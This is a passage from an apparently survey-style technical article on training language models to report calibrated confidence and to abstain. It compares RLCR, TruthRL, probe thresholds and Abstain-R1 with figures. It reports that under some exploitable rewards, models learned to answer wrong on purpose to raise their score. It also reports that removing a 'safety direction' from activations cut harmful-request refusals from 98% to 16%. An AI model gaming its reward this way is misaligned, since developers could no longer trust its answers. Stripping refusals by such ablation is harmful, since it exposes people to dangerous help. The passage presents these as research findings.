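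A procedure that the model has to write out, as in the escalation training, would fail in this way. The experiment doesn't show whether the procedure makes the model use an estimate it already had or form a better one, because Aggarwal diagnosed the fault in larger models but trained a different model. The training also left the model's stated confidence poorly calibrated. The training examples contained only the probabilities 10% and 90%, and in the format without reasoning the model reported an average confidence of 84% on answerable questions but got 57% of them right.

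### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of training the decision, developers can reward a model for reporting how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q. It then receives

reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if wrong = −q²

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

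p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals the chance of being right p, where the score is p². A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% has an expected score of 0.36, while one that claims 100% on the same answer has an expected score of only 0.20. Since p² grows with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

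Leaving out the reward for being right would stop this from working. An honest 60% answer would then earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards can be exploited this way. Adding a logarithmic penalty to the reward for correctness isn't safe, because the penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, so the model again earns more by being wrong on purpose. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards sometimes learned to do this.

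Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points |
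| Ordinary training, token probability | 0.72 | 36 points | 0.60 | 42 points |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 7 points | 0.58 | 24 points |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 3 points | 0.68 | 21 points |

Accuracy on the training task was about the same, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for ordinary training. RLCR improved both the ranking and the scale of stated confidence. But on the training task, the token probabilities after ordinary training ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so RLCR may have improved the model's report more than the information behind it. On the other question sets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers clearly better than those token probabilities did.

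Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR-trained model had an error of 9 points even without that reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR doesn't set a threshold for answering, because the model always has to answer. Someone still has to apply a rule to the confidence it reports, and the remaining calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions would affect that rule. If the error were all overconfidence, a threshold of 75% reported confidence would in effect allow answers with a 54% chance of being right. The experiments also didn't test whether the model would act on its reported confidence when allowed to abstain.

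The choice of reward also determines which thresholds matter most in training. Tan and colleagues show that rewards of this kind amount to playing the answer-or-abstain game at every threshold t, with a penalty of t / (1 − t), and adding up the results. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the same formula as Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score, while weighting each by 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward. With the RLCR weights, penalties above 10 carry less than 1% of the total, compared with 9% under equal weights, so RLCR rewards a model very little for distinguishing 92% from 99%. A developer who expects harmful errors might prefer equal weights, although Tan and colleagues found that this reward tends to make models more underconfident than the other rewards they compared.

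Other follow-ups change the training process. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration push a model's weights in conflicting directions. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible end point of training, not the route to it. Ma and colleagues train the two separately and report the best calibration of the methods they tested, with the same accuracy as ordinary training. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. Both methods try to improve the confidence estimate and do not address the threshold.

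### Rewards for abstaining

TruthRL directly rewards the decision to answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. With this penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the best threshold for answering is 50% confidence. On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstentions also earned −1, accuracy reached 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained and got 39.5% wrong.

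Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. A reward of r puts the best threshold at (1 + r) / 2, by the same arithmetic as in *I-CALM*.

| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
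| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they scored all three models at a penalty of 1, the penalty that reward trains for. At a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does best and is the only one that beats abstaining on everything.

These figures suggest that the reward moved the threshold. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 led to 9.7 more abstentions and 6.1 fewer right answers per 100 questions, so about 63% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. That is between the old threshold of 50% and the new one of 75%, as expected. The estimate is rough because it treats two separately trained models as if they differed only in their threshold.

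Wei and colleagues credit the improvement to better recognition of what the model doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested that explanation by splitting the improvement into two parts:

errors left = errors before − errors corrected (net) − errors withheld

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and training makes it withhold 300 answers, 250 of which would have been wrong. If its other answers stay the same, 150 of the remaining 700 are wrong, or 21%. If training also corrects 30 of those errors, the rate falls to 17%, but that further drop comes from more accurate answers rather than better abstention.

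Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with an external rule applied to the untrained model, with both answering the same number of questions. The rule sampled several answers and judged confidence by how much their meanings varied. Of the answers withheld, 84.3% of TruthRL's and 84.6% of the external rule's would originally have been wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers. TruthRL may well have improved the model's own decisions about when to abstain, but no further than an external rule could.

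That result led Zhang and colleagues to train models only for accuracy and decide when to abstain by applying a threshold to the output of a probe that predicts correctness from activations. At the same number of answers, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did at least as well in 10 of 27 comparisons. The threshold can also be adjusted to change how often the model answers. Retraining TruthRL with different abstention rewards barely changed this in their runs, unlike in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

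Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, and recovering most of the loss required refitting the probe. But an external threshold doesn't always work better than training. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single high penalty outperformed an external threshold.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a different kind of abstention, for questions with missing or contradictory information. On these questions, "I don't know" scores 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing adds 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. The model therefore has to estimate the chance that the question has an answer. The reward gives it no reason to decline an answerable question that is too hard for it.

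| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | −0.43 |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 0.97 |
| After training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.30 |
| After training without the −1 penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 1.28 |

In the d′ column, the response is declining to answer. Before training, the model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Five examples in the prompt produced most of the improvement in d′, and training added a smaller gain. The model could therefore already recognise many faulty questions but needed prompting to act on that.

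Removing the −1 penalty hardly changed d′ but made the model decline much more readily, because it lowered the threshold for declining. For a model that gets 60% of answerable questions right and can always explain what is missing, declining is the better choice when the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds about 62% with the penalty, or 38% without it.

Other abstention training has mostly moved the criterion. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with Trust-Align, a method for improving abstention. The model declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. With the same prompt template and no fine-tuning, the original model declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Those rates give a d′ of 1.4 without the fine-tuning and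 1.1 with it.

### Side effects on safety refusals

Models also decline harmful requests. If the two kinds of refusal share internal mechanisms, making a model decline difficult questions less often might also make it help with dangerous requests more often.

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that separates questions the model can't answer from those it can. The average cosine between the two was 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Abstention on unanswerable questions went from 82% to 88%, which could be chance.

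The reverse test is less informative. Removing the abstention direction only weakly affected abstention, so the test can't show whether a successful attack on abstention would leave safety refusals intact.

Other studies find more overlap. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that models decline for other reasons, such as missing information. Removing a direction built from all kinds of refusal suppressed them all. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding either a knowledge or a safety direction generally made models refuse more, even on prompts they would normally accept. The parts specific to each direction mainly changed the reason the models gave. *Abstention Direction in Large Language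 Models* (2026) also found partly shared directions, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the detail that should make a model abstain.

These findings can fit together because removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while adding one tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Abstention may not depend on the safety direction, even though pushing hard along either the abstention or the safety direction triggers refusal. The size of the overlap also seems to depend on the model and on how researchers choose their prompts.

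The risk therefore depends on the repair. An external threshold that withholds doubtful answers can't weaken safety refusals, because it leaves the model's activations alone. Steering or retraining a model to answer more might weaken them, so a developer who does either should measure refusals of harmful requests before and after. Buchan found the damage from steering against sycophancy only through a similar check, on cases where the user was right. A developer who steers a model to abstain more should instead test it on harmless questions that it used to answer well.
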